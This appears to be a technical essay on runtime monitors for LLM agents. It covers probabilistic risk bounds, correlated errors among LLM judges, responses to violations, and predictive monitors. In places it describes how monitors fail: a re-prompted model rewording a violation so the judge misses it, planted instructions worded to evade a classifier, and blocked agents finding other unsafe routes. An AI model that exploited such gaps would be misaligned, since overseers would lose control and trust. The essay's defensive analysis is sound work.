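An agent's next action often depends on several uncertain facts. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that must not send an outside service anything based on a message about a company called XYZ Corp. One message from the user contains unreleased revenue figures for "Project Horizon", and another asks for a press release based on those figures. Neither message names XYZ Corp. A classifier estimates a 0.45 probability that the revenue message is about XYZ Corp and a 0.25 probability that the press-release message is.

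A monitor that applies a threshold of 0.5 to each probability separately counts both 0.45 and 0.25 as "no" and allows the call. But if the two facts are independent, the probability that at least one message is about XYZ Corp is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75 ≈ 0.59, which is above the threshold. The monitor misses this because it applies the threshold before combining the probabilities, so it treats a risk of 0.45 the same as a risk of 0.01.

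Lowering the threshold doesn't solve this. At 0.2, the monitor would block a call that depends only on the press-release message, which is probably harmless. It would still allow a call that depends on twenty messages with a risk of 0.1 each, although their combined risk is 88% if the risks are independent. The monitor should combine the probabilities and then apply one threshold to the result.

### When nobody knows how the facts are related

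Independence is itself a guess. If $A$ has probability $p$ and $B$ has probability $q$, the Fréchet bounds give the full range of possibilities:

$$\max(p,q) \le \Pr(A \text{ or } B) \le \min(1,\,p+q)$$

$$\max(0,\,p+q-1) \le \Pr(A \text{ and } B) \le \min(p,q)$$

The risk for the two messages is between 0.45 and 0.70. It is 0.70 if the messages are never both about XYZ Corp, and 0.45 if the press-release message is about XYZ Corp only when the revenue message is too. The low end seems more plausible because both messages concern the same figures. Solko-Breslin and colleagues treat blocking as the correct decision, but a risk of 0.45 would be under their threshold. A monitor has to use 0.70 if it must be safe under any dependence between the messages.

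### The worst case for a file

Solko-Breslin and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind extend this reasoning to whole runs. An engineer measures how often each tool fails and takes an upper confidence limit on that rate. The engineer then writes the policy in Datalog, a language in which rules such as "a merged file is sensitive if either source is" derive new facts from known ones. As the agent works, the monitor builds a derivation graph, which links each derived fact to the facts it came from. Before a risky action, the monitor computes the highest probability of a violation consistent with the measured figures, allowing for every possible dependence between the facts.

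In the main example, an agent removes sensitive data from file A, merges the result with file B, copies the merged file and sends it to an outside vendor. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1.

| Step | The result is sensitive if | Worst case | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redact A | A is sensitive and redaction fails | min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.100 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.090 |
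| Merge with B | redacted A is sensitive or B is | 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.300 | 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.018 = 0.272 |
| Copy | the merged file is sensitive | 0.300 | 0.272 |

In the worst case, redaction fails only when A is sensitive, and A never leaks when B is sensitive. If the company blocks any transfer with a risk of 30% or more, the worst-case monitor blocks this one, but a monitor that assumes independence allows it.

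Calculating the risk step by step gives the right answer here because each fact is used only once. If the agent merged file B with a copy of file B, the same procedure would give 0.4, although the true risk is 0.2. The exact method therefore evaluates the whole graph at once.

The 2.8-point difference in the example is small compared with the likely error in the inputs. It also depends on how the engineer measured the redaction tool. If the tool failed on 10% of files that contained sensitive data, that rate is already conditional on the file being sensitive, so the probability of a leak from A is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 without assuming independence. The worst case for the merged file is then 0.29, which is under the limit.

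Dependence matters much more when safety relies on two checks both failing rarely. Suppose the agent runs the redactor twice. Under independence, the failure rate falls from 10% to 1%. But if the tool doesn't recognise a certain format of account number, it will miss that number both times, and the second run adds nothing. In general, if each run fails with probability $p$ and the failures have correlation $\rho$,

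$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) estimated this correlation for judges that compared the same two answers repeatedly. It was 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 for another. If a redactor's failures were as strongly correlated, two runs would still both fail 7% to 10% of the time. The worst-case method assumes 10% unless the engineer supplies information about the dependence, for example that the failures are independent.

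### An estimate that can only be too high

The exact calculation needs a separate unknown for every combination of true and false facts. Six facts have 64 combinations and 30 facts have over a billion, which is too many to compute while an agent waits. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use a semidefinite relaxation, which keeps only the probability of each fact and the probability that each pair of facts is true together. For 30 facts, that is 465 probabilities. Pairs are enough to express the policy because any Datalog rule can be split into steps that combine at most two facts.

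The solver searches for the table of these numbers that gives the highest risk. The table must satisfy the policy's rules and the measured limits, and no weighted sum of the facts may have a negative variance. Every real probability distribution produces a table that meets these conditions, so the search always includes the true worst case.

However, some tables that pass don't correspond to any real distribution. For example, the variance test accepts a table in which three coins are fair and each pair lands on two heads one time in eight. This is impossible because at least two of three coins always match, so the pairs must land on two heads at least one time in six on average. Because the solver includes impossible tables, it can overestimate the risk and block an action that the exact method would allow, but it never allows an action that the exact method would block.

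### How many needless blocks

The researchers tested the relaxation on recorded runs from Intercode (shell-command tasks) and ATBench (agent runs with tool calls), leaving out runs too large for the exact calculation. With risk limits of 20%, 50% and 80%, the relaxation blocked every run whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit. It made needless blocks in only one of the six combinations of dataset and limit, where they were 1.7% of the total. With a limit of 20%, the best monitor that applied a threshold to each fact separately missed 28% of the risky Intercode runs.

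These results are weak evidence of how many leaks the method would prevent. The researchers used the exact worst case as ground truth, so the perfect detection rate follows from the proof. They also generated the classifier and redactor probabilities at random. A run that was safe in reality but risky in the worst case counted as a correct block, so the 1.7% excludes most of the needless blocks a user would notice.

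The independence assumption also accounts for only some of the missed risky runs. A simulation that assumed independence missed 40% of the risky Intercode runs at the 20% limit, but it picked a random probability for each fact from the measured range, while the worst-case method could use the top of the range. When the simulation used the top as well, it missed only 4% at the 20% limit, though it still missed 17% at the 50% limit.

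Assuming independence can also cause needless blocks. If several files tend to be sensitive together, the chance that at least one is sensitive is lower than independence implies. In a version of the test with strongly related files and a 20% limit, 39% of the simulation's blocks were needless. The relaxation used the information about the files, and 2% of its blocks were needless.

The relaxation took 0.22 seconds on average for an Intercode run and 0.30 seconds for an ATBench run. The main alternative, Praline, an earlier system from *Probabilistic Inference for Datalog with Correlated Inputs* (2025), took 1.0 seconds for Intercode and 7.2 seconds for ATBench. Praline was faster on a set of cryptography problems with more known dependencies, taking 0.33 seconds compared with 1.9 seconds for the relaxation.

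Combining checks is harder over long runs. If an agent merges 50 files that each have a 2% chance of being sensitive, the chance that at least one is sensitive is 2% if the files are always sensitive together, 64% if they are independent, and 100% in the worst case. Without some information about how the files are related, the monitor has to assume the worst case and will eventually block everything.

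The method also assumes that attackers can't change the tools' error rates, even if they know the policy and the rates. This is a large assumption for a defence against hidden instructions, since whoever plants instructions in a file can also word the file so that the classifier misses them. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest giving the tools only trusted inputs or making them robust to attack, but they don't test whether either works.

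### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Engineers met the same problem long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. This works very well if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do by having 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.

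Every program passed 200 acceptance tests and then more than 99% of a million further tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests. This actually happened on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight programs failed.

The students had worked separately but had found the same parts difficult. In one case, more than one student remembered only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line when a given point is the corner of the angle. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program also failed on all 37 of those tests. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may be less reliable than it would be if the programs failed independently, not that it is useless.

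Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using 48 programs that AI coding agents wrote in three programming languages. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with 115 expected. Many programs used the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of the gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. Voting is therefore useful when nobody knows which program is bad, but the benefit is modest if ordinary testing would have exposed it.

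### Nine judges, about two votes

Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

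This limits what a panel of judges can add. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, much as a judge does under Rule 2. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\bar\rho$, the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. By this formula, no number of similar judges could be worth more than about 2.6.

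The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second dataset, the panel did clearly worse than its best member, at 77.7% against 84.2%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Some of these errors are debatable, because at least 80% of human labellers agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 items, so a judge could be marked wrong for agreeing with a large minority of people.

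Other panels have done little or no better than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge juries beat the best single judge by 0.06%. A team needs labelled examples to identify its best judge, but it needs them anyway to measure that judge's error rates.

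*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested newer models as judges of pairs of answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each 91% to 93% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, so their three votes provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes.

The number of effective votes measures how much independent information a panel of models provides. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six frontier models doubled this number from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. A panel of just GPT, Claude and Grok scored 93.3%, so a panel can gain effective votes and still be less accurate than a smaller one. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was the most accurate.

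Wrong labels may account for some of the measured correlation. If a label is wrong, every judge that answers correctly is marked wrong on that item. Suppose three judges each appear to be wrong 8% of the time, but half of those errors are bad labels and the rest are independent. Their errors would then have a correlation of about 0.48, not far below the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, the correlation among ten open-model judges barely changed. But those judges were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, so label errors would affect their correlation much less than that of the frontier models.

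The same doubt applies to *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), which compares language models with a cheaper, faster checker. On 82 of the 83 items where that checker confidently disagreed with the label, the median verdict of three language models matched the checker's answer. Either very different checkers make the same mistakes, or some of the labels are wrong. A person would have to reread the 82 items to find out.

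### What a second judge adds

Suppose the shop's assistant breaks Rule 2 in 200 of 10,000 replies, and its judge misses 10% of them. The shop adds a second judge with the same miss rate and flags a reply if either judge objects. The formula for the two redactor runs gives the number of violations that both judges miss:

| Correlation between misses | Share that both miss | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|
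| 0 (independent) | 1.0% | 2 |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 6 |
| 0.39 (Kohli's panel) | 4.5% | 9 |
| 0.56 (GPT, Claude and Grok) | 6.0% | 12 |
| 0.95 (the same judge again) | 9.6% | 19 |

With one judge, the shop misses 20 violations. Adding a second judge reduces that to 12 if its errors have a correlation of 0.56 with the first judge's, or to 2 if its errors are independent. The correlations in the studies cover all errors, so the correlation for the shop's misses alone could be higher or lower.

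Flagging a reply when either judge flags it also causes more false alarms. If each judge wrongly flags 5% of compliant replies and those errors also have a correlation of 0.56, false alarms rise from 490 with one judge to about 695 with two. If the shop flags only replies that both judges flag, false alarms fall to about 285, but missed violations rise from 20 to 28. The choice depends on whether a missed violation or a false alarm is worse for the shop.

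Adding a less accurate judge to a strong one can sometimes catch more violations than adding a second strong judge, because its errors may be less correlated with the first judge's. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between a frontier model's errors and those of a weaker open model. Suppose a strong judge misses 8% of violations. Adding a second judge that also misses 8%, with errors correlated at 0.56, would leave 4.8% of violations undetected. Adding a weak judge that misses 34%, with errors correlated at 0.07, would leave 3.6%. But if the weak judge also flags a third of compliant replies, the operator can't act on its flags.

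The safest way to estimate how often both judges miss a violation is to count those cases directly, though this takes as many labelled violations as putting an upper bound on one judge's miss rate. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that life-critical software requires failure rates too low for experiments to justify assuming independence. Until the shop has enough labels, it can promise only that the pair misses no more violations than the better judge does alone.

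## What should the system do when a check fails or is about to fail?

A verdict prevents harm only if the system acts on it. The simplest action is to stop the run, and *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) works out the limits of that response.

### What stopping a run can enforce

Schneider's monitor checks each step before a program takes it and stops the program if the step would break the requirement. The monitor can use only what has happened so far, so it can enforce only safety properties, which forbid bad events that can be detected from a finite trace. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it stops any program that is about to send a message in the second state.

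The weak version of Rule 1 is a safety property, because a refund before any identity check is a bad event that the payment tool can block. The strong version also requires a check to happen at some point, and stopping the conversation can't make that happen. Schneider makes the same point about a seller whose customer has paid. A monitor can block everything the seller might do except deliver, but the seller can still do nothing.

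Some violations are easy to detect but impossible to prevent by stopping the assistant. If the shop promises an answer within 60 seconds, a monitor can report a missed deadline immediately, but stopping the assistant can't prevent the miss because time keeps passing. If the limit is instead on the number of steps the program takes, stopping it prevents a violation, though the customer still gets no answer.

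The monitor must also recognise every form of the forbidden event. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside the system. If the shop's monitor watches only the payment tool, the assistant can still give a gift card to an unchecked customer.

### Holding actions back

A shop that blocks every refund never breaks Rule 1, so compliance alone is a poor standard. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) uses two standards. A monitor is sound if everything it outputs obeys the requirement, and transparent if it leaves the meaning of compliant runs unchanged. Blocking every refund is sound, but it isn't transparent because it also stops refunds that comply with the rule.

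They also study a stronger monitor that can suppress actions and insert new ones. Suppose the shop requires a ledger entry for every refund, and the assistant issues the refund first. A monitor that can only stop the run must either block the refund or risk the entry never being made. The stronger monitor holds the refund back, reports success to the assistant, and releases both actions when the entry arrives. Databases handle transactions similarly.

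Ligatti and colleagues prove that this technique can enforce any computable "renewal property" that an empty run satisfies. Under a renewal property, an endless run complies exactly when there are infinitely many points at which the run so far complies. All safety properties are renewal properties, and so are some rules that contain "eventually". The rule "every return case that opens must eventually close" is not, because a new case might always open before the last one closes, and the monitor would then never reach a point where it can release anything.

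The technique works only if the monitor can hold back an action while the program continues as if it had happened. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that sends an email and waits for the answer, where this is impossible. The shop's replies have the same problem, because the customer has to read one before responding. A false reply can also be expensive. Alamdari and colleagues mention a 2024 case in which Air Canada was responsible for its chatbot's false statements. The shop therefore has to check a reply before sending it. Insertion has limits too, since a monitor can start an identity check but can't answer the security question for the customer.

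These theorems assume that the monitor can decide exactly whether a trace complies. When an LLM judge checks Rule 2, missed violations make the monitor unsound, and false alarms make it less than transparent.

### Five responses

Restarting an ordinary program on the same input usually produces the same violation. A language model may write something else, so the shop has more choices when a check fails:

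- Block the reply or tool call.
- Resample, which means drawing another output from the same prompt.
- Re-prompt, which means telling the model which rule it broke and asking again.
- Substitute another model, or the same model with different instructions.
- Escalate to a person.

Schneider already considered notifying a program of its error so that it could try another step, but he saw no gain because this doesn't enlarge the set of enforceable requirements. Notifying a language model is still useful because more customers get an answer.

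Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, let users write the response into the rule. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and what to do if they all hold. A version of Rule 1 could look like this:

```
rule @refund_needs_check
trigger refund
check !identity_checked
enforce stop
end
```

AgentSpec can stop the run, ask the user, carry out a fixed action, or tell the model about the violation and have it choose again. Its conditions are functions in ordinary code, so a rule like Rule 2 needs a function that calls a judge.

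AgentSpec reports in its abstract that it prevented over 90% of unsafe executions by a coding agent. In the detailed results, the agent tried to run 422 programs in response to risky requests, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. The share rises to 91% if we exclude two types of bug that the agent's programs turned out not to contain. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested. They also tested the rules only on risky requests, so the experiment didn't measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

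A test with a simulated household robot included both hazardous and safe tasks. With AgentSpec, the robot carried out no hazardous tasks in any of the ten categories, compared with up to 79% of those in a category without it. The share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%, so the rules prevented about one in 13 of the safe tasks that would otherwise have succeeded. Good rules take work to write. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote them, they caught 71% of the household hazards and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios, while the handwritten rules prevented violations in all eight.

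### Retrying until a reply passes

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) explains that resampling is appealing because a system with a perfect checker can keep drawing answers until one is correct. Unit tests and LLM judges are imperfect checkers, so some wrong answers pass.

Suppose a share $v$ of the assistant's drafts for a given question break Rule 2, and the judge has miss rate $m$ and false positive rate $f$. Of all drafts, a share $vm$ break the rule and pass, and a share $(1-v)(1-f)$ follow it and pass. The share of accepted drafts that break the rule is therefore

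$$\frac{vm}{vm + (1-v)(1-f)}.$$

The number of retries doesn't appear in this formula. More retries make the customer more likely to get an answer, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be right.

In Claude Code's auto mode, the error rates $m$ and $f$ are 17% and 0.4%. At those error rates, if 20% of the drafts for a question break the rule, 4% of the accepted drafts do. If 95% of the drafts break it, 76% of the accepted drafts do. The judge still rejects most of the bad drafts in the second case, but good drafts are so rare that most accepted drafts break the rule.

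Errors therefore collect on the hard questions. Suppose the shop gets 10,000 questions. For 9,800 of them, 1% of drafts break the rule, and for the other 200, 95% do. Without a judge, the shop would send 288 bad replies. With one, the result depends on how many attempts the assistant gets:

| Attempts allowed | Bad replies sent | Questions without an accepted reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 278 |
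| 2 | 75 | 126 |
| 3 | 95 | 98 |
| Unlimited | 170 | 0 |

The second attempt sends replies to 152 more customers, and about 26 of those replies are bad. The third adds only 28 replies, and 20 of them are bad. After one rejection, the question has a 57% chance of being one of the 200 hard ones, and after two the chance is 99%. In this example, the shop should pass the question to a person after the second rejection, much as auto mode returns to the user after repeated blocks.

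Later work also treats the number of attempts as something to choose carefully. The choice matters because a checker's errors limit how much resampling can help, as *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) points out. In the tests in *Give Up to Get More* (2026), inputs with lower pass rates also produced longer outputs. Each attempt at a hard question therefore takes more compute and is less likely to succeed.

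The calculation assumes that every draft is an independent draw with the same $v$ and $m$. At temperature zero the model will mostly repeat the rejected reply, so resampling achieves little. Re-prompting is meant to lower $v$. If naming the broken rule lowers it from 95% to 50%, the share of accepted drafts that are bad falls from 76% to 15%. But the model may also reword the violation so that the judge misses it. If this raises the miss rate to 50%, the share falls only to 33%.

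The judge's miss rate on the question at hand matters here, and it can be far above the judge's average. It can also rise when the model is upgraded. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models more often produce wrong outputs that pass a fixed check.

### Choosing the draft with the best score

A system can write several drafts and send the one that the judge scores highest, instead of stopping at the first that passes. Each extra draft can increase the chance of sending a bad reply. Suppose 5% of drafts contain a generous false promise that the judge scores above any correct reply. The system then sends a false promise whenever at least one draft contains it, which happens 5% of the time with one draft, 40% with ten and 92% with 50.

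That example is extreme. If the judge usually gives bad replies low scores, choosing the highest-scoring of a few drafts helps. But each additional draft is another chance to produce a rare mistake that the judge scores highly, and the winning score tends to overstate the reply's quality. Adding judges that miss the same errors can even make a wrong answer more likely to pass, according to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*.

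### Predicting a violation from past runs

Sometimes a check on the next action comes too late. Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. Leaving is harmless at first, but when the ten minutes are nearly up, the robot may be too far away to get back in time. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates the risk earlier.

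To use ProbGuard, an engineer first picks a few yes/no conditions, such as "the stove is on" and "the robot is in the kitchen". Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard then counts how often past runs moved from one state to another and turns the counts into probabilities, which gives a Markov chain. It adds one to the count of every possible move, so that a move missing from the past runs doesn't get a probability of zero. While the agent works, ProbGuard looks up the agent's current state and computes the probability that it will never reach an unsafe one. It intervenes if this probability falls below a threshold $\theta$.

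For Rule 1, one state might be "refund requested, identity not checked". Suppose that in past conversations, 70% of the next steps from this state were successful checks, 10% were refunds, and 20% left the state unchanged. If a check makes the rest of the conversation safe, the probability $u$ of a violation satisfies $u = 0.1 + 0.2u$, so $u$ is 12.5%. The probability of staying safe is 87.5%, so a monitor with $\theta = 0.9$ would intervene.

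The researchers tested ProbGuard on a self-driving system, which doesn't use a language model, and on a simulated household robot run by GPT-4o-mini. In each of seven driving scenarios that ended in a violation, ProbGuard gave a warning first. With $\theta = 0.3$, it raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds before the violation, with three of the warnings coming less than a second ahead. The abstract also mentions warnings up to 38.66 seconds ahead, but those require $\theta = 0.7$, where the false positive rate was 100%.

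The household results show what interventions cost. The last column below is calculated from the two before it:

| Response | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Completed tasks lost per unsafe run prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | |
| Stop, $\theta = 0.3$ | 29.2% | 49.0% | 0.91 |
| Stop, $\theta = 0.5$ | 21.4% | 41.1% | 0.95 |
| Stop, $\theta = 0.7$ | 5.2% | 20.3% | 1.10 |
| Stop, $\theta = 0.9$ | 2.6% | 10.4% | 1.29 |
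| Re-prompt, $\theta = 0.9$ | 14.1% | 47.7% | 0.44 |

Stopping runs at random would lose about 1.46 completed tasks for each unsafe run prevented, because that is the ratio of completed to unsafe runs without a monitor. The strictest setting does only a little better, removing 94% of the unsafe runs but also 82% of the successful ones. The chain evidently doesn't separate unsafe runs from safe ones very well.

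Re-prompting makes much better use of the same weak prediction because a false alarm leads to some extra computation instead of ending the task. It resulted in fewer unsafe runs and more completed tasks than stopping at 0.5. Stopping at 0.9 prevents 11 more unsafe runs per 100 than re-prompting does, but completes 37 fewer tasks. That is worthwhile only if an unsafe run does more harm than about three completed tasks do good.

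### When the learned model is wrong

A lack of data may explain part of the weakness. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues learned each ProbGuard chain from 30 runs. By their analysis, they would need at least 185 runs, and up to about 100,000 for some household tasks, to be 95% confident that the estimated probability is within ten percentage points of the true value.

More runs don't help if the states leave out something important. A Markov chain treats all conversations in the same state alike. Suppose half of the shop's unchecked refund requests are routine, with a 2% risk of a violation, while in the other half the customer demands immediate payment and the risk is 23%. The chain gives every one of these requests a risk of about 12.5%. With $\theta = 0.9$ the monitor interrupts the routine conversations too, and with $\theta = 0.85$ it lets the dangerous ones continue. Adding a condition for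 customer pressure would fix this, but a labeler would have to recognise the pressure, and its mistakes would put conversations in the wrong state.

ProbGuard also learns its chain before deployment and doesn't update it. If the shop moves to a new language model, the probabilities still describe the old one. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) proposes learning while the agent works. It records each action and its result, updates a model of the agent's behaviour, and periodically computes figures such as the probability of success or the expected number of steps left. It can then raise an alert or trigger an automatic response.

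Continuous learning can still be slow to detect a change. Suppose 1% of 1,000 past conversations contained a violation, and a new model raises the rate to 10%. If AgentGuard weights all observations equally, its estimate after 100 new conversations is only about 1.8%. Using only recent conversations would make the estimate adjust faster but also make it noisier.

AgentGuard's success probability can overstate the agent's chance of success. Its model is a Markov decision process, which estimates what will follow each action but not which action the agent will choose. Koohestani uses the maximum probability, which assumes that the agent always makes the best choice. In his example, a program-repair agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls 25% of the time. If the first approach led to a fix in 20% of cases and the second in 60%, the maximum would be 60%, but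 the agent would actually succeed 30% of the time. An operator waiting for a low figure would intervene too late. Koohestani presents AgentGuard as a proof of concept and doesn't measure whether its alerts help. Developers also have to define its states by hand, so it can have the same problem with poor abstractions as ProbGuard.

### Sampling possible futures

The extended version of TRAC, the temporal monitor of Alamdari and colleagues, needs no past runs. Before each step, it has the agent's model write several possible continuations without carrying them out. The monitor checks each one, and the share that contains a violation is the estimated risk. In the experiments, the continuations were three steps long. If the risk exceeded a threshold, TRAC used one of three interventions:

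- Resample: draw five outputs and keep the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- Inject: describe the part of the rule that is still unfulfilled in the prompt, and tell the model to comply.
- Switch: take the next step from the same model with a prompt that contains the rules but not the task.

Each method had 40 runs in each of three simulated environments. The agents already had the rules in their prompts, so any improvement was in addition to the effect of prompting. For every combination of model and environment, at least one intervention lowered the violation rate, and task performance didn't fall significantly. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because if the three interventions had no effect and their results were independent, at least one would still look better than no intervention about 88% of the time. Alamdari and colleagues report that the reductions were consistent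 overall, but a shop would have to find out which intervention works for its own assistant.

Because TRAC samples from the current model, its predictions adjust immediately when the model changes. However, the continuations contain no new input, so in the shop's case they would leave out the customer who writes "just pay me now" at the next turn. They also miss a violation four steps away, so they can't predict slow dangers like the unattended stove. Detecting rare violations takes many samples. If the true risk is 10%, five continuations will all look safe 59% of the time, and they already require 15 extra model outputs per step. Labelling errors also matter, because choosing the output with the fewest predicted violations favours any output whose violation the labeler misses.

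### What an interruption is worth

A predictive monitor should intervene when the harm it expects to prevent exceeds the good work it expects to interrupt. If a violation costs $H$, a needless interruption costs $C$, and the probability of staying safe is $s$, this means intervening when $(1-s)H > sC$. The right threshold is therefore

$$\theta = \frac{H}{H+C}.$$

Suppose an interruption costs the shop $4 in staff time. The threshold should then be 0.96 when the assistant is about to refund $96, but 0.5 when it is about to refund $4. By the same formula, a threshold of 0.3 makes sense only if a violation is less than half as bad as a needless interruption. A car crash is far worse than a needless interruption, yet 0.3 was the only one of ProbGuard's three thresholds that produced no false alarms in the driving tests. This is probably because the chain's probabilities were wrong, since it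 gave safe drives less than a 70% chance of staying safe.

The formula also assumes that an intervention prevents the harm, but an agent may find another way to cause it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, describes an experiment with agents that carry out customer transactions. Blocking stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they turned to other unsafe routes. The survey calls this the "verifier tax" and warns that the evidence for it comes from a single study. ContrAgent did far better on customer-service tasks, so the effect isn't inevitable. It probably depends on whether the rules cover the other unsafe routes and whether the agent has a permitted way to finish the task.

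The number of blocked actions doesn't show which of these two outcomes occurred. To compare responses, the shop should count the conversations in which the customer got the right result and the assistant broke no rule.

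## Who verifies the verifier?

To count the conversations in which the assistant broke no rule, the shop has to decide which replies broke Rule 2. It uses an LLM judge for this, and the judge can be wrong. A second model could check the judge, but the second model can be wrong too. The worry can be written as an argument with three premises:

1. The shop shouldn't rely on a fallible component's output until something has checked it.
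2. Every checker is itself a fallible component.
3. A checker is no more reliable than whatever it checks.

The first two premises imply that the chain of checkers never ends. The third implies that adding more checkers brings the shop no closer to a reply it can trust.

If every checker is a language model, the argument is nearly right, because judges from different companies share many errors. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that a chain of models judging each other can become consistent while drifting from human judgement. A shared preference, such as one for fluency over accuracy, can grow stronger along the chain. Each of the usual answers to the argument rejects one of its premises.

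### A small part that needs no checker

Some checkers are exact, so the chain of verifiers can stop with them. Mathematicians can prove that a monitor gives the right verdict for its formula. *Monitoring Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) cites monitors for which researchers have proved the program itself correct, not only the method behind it. A proof assistant checks such proofs with a small core program that experts can inspect. That core could still contain a bug, but this is a much smaller worry than a judge that misses 10% of violations.

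Ferrando therefore wants the construction of monitors and the enforcement of their verdicts to remain formal. Language models may suggest requirements or predict what will happen next, but the system ignores any suggestion it can't verify.

This answer is right about the monitor, but most of the risk lies in the event labels and the formula. TRAC's guarantee assumes a perfect labeler, so a model that labels events can still cause wrong verdicts. The formula may also not match what the shop intended. Dantas and colleagues point out that an exact checker with the wrong formula can report no violation for an unsafe plan, which is worse than having no checker if people then stop looking for problems.

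### Translating a rule into a formula

People usually write requirements in ordinary language, and few of them know temporal logic. Cohen and Peled (2024), in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, had GPT-4 translate the requirement and build the monitor as well. They used a version of LTL that looks back from the current step. "Once $p$" means that $p$ has been true at some step so far, and "historically $p$" means that it has been true at every step so far. Rule 1 becomes

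$$\text{historically}\,(\text{refund} \rightarrow \text{once check}).$$

The procedure has four stages:

1. GPT-4 replaces each condition in the sentence with a variable and translates the result into a formula.
2. It breaks the formula into a tree and writes one equation for each part. It then counts the variables and operators to see whether any have gone missing, and starts this stage again if the counts differ.
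3. It writes a monitor in Python, following a standard algorithm that the prompt describes.
4. It writes one trace that should satisfy the original sentence and one that should violate it, then runs the monitor on both. If either verdict is unexpected, it writes a new monitor.

GPT-4 translated 28 of 30 test sentences correctly. With the counting step, it broke down all 30 formulas correctly, up from 25. Cohen and Peled then ran the whole procedure on 15 requirements and compared each resulting monitor with an established tool on 1,000 random traces. They report 94.34% accuracy. That figure can't be a share of 15 monitors, but most of the monitors were evidently correct.

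The model's own final test was less reliable. Its results matched the comparison for 11 of the 15 monitors, but it wrongly rejected the other four. Incorrect traces probably caused these rejections. In a separate experiment, 78 of the 90 traces meant to satisfy a requirement did satisfy it, and 85 of the 90 meant to violate one did violate it. If these errors are independent, at least one of the two test traces is wrong for about 18% of requirements. When a trace is wrong, the procedure rejects every correct monitor, and only a faulty one can pass.

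Some errors can get past all four stages. Counting variables and operators can't detect that the model has swapped "refund" and "check", since the swap leaves both counts unchanged. The two traces would probably expose the swap, but they can miss subtler mistakes. Suppose the shop wants a fresh identity check before each refund, and the model writes the formula above, which requires only one. The shop's rule and the formula both allow a check followed by a refund and forbid a refund with no check. They differ only on longer traces, such as one check followed by two refunds. The model may also misread the sentence and then write traces that fit its misreading.

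The shop can avoid some of this risk by using the model only for the translation. Exact tools already turn formulas into monitors, and Cohen and Peled used one to grade GPT-4's output.

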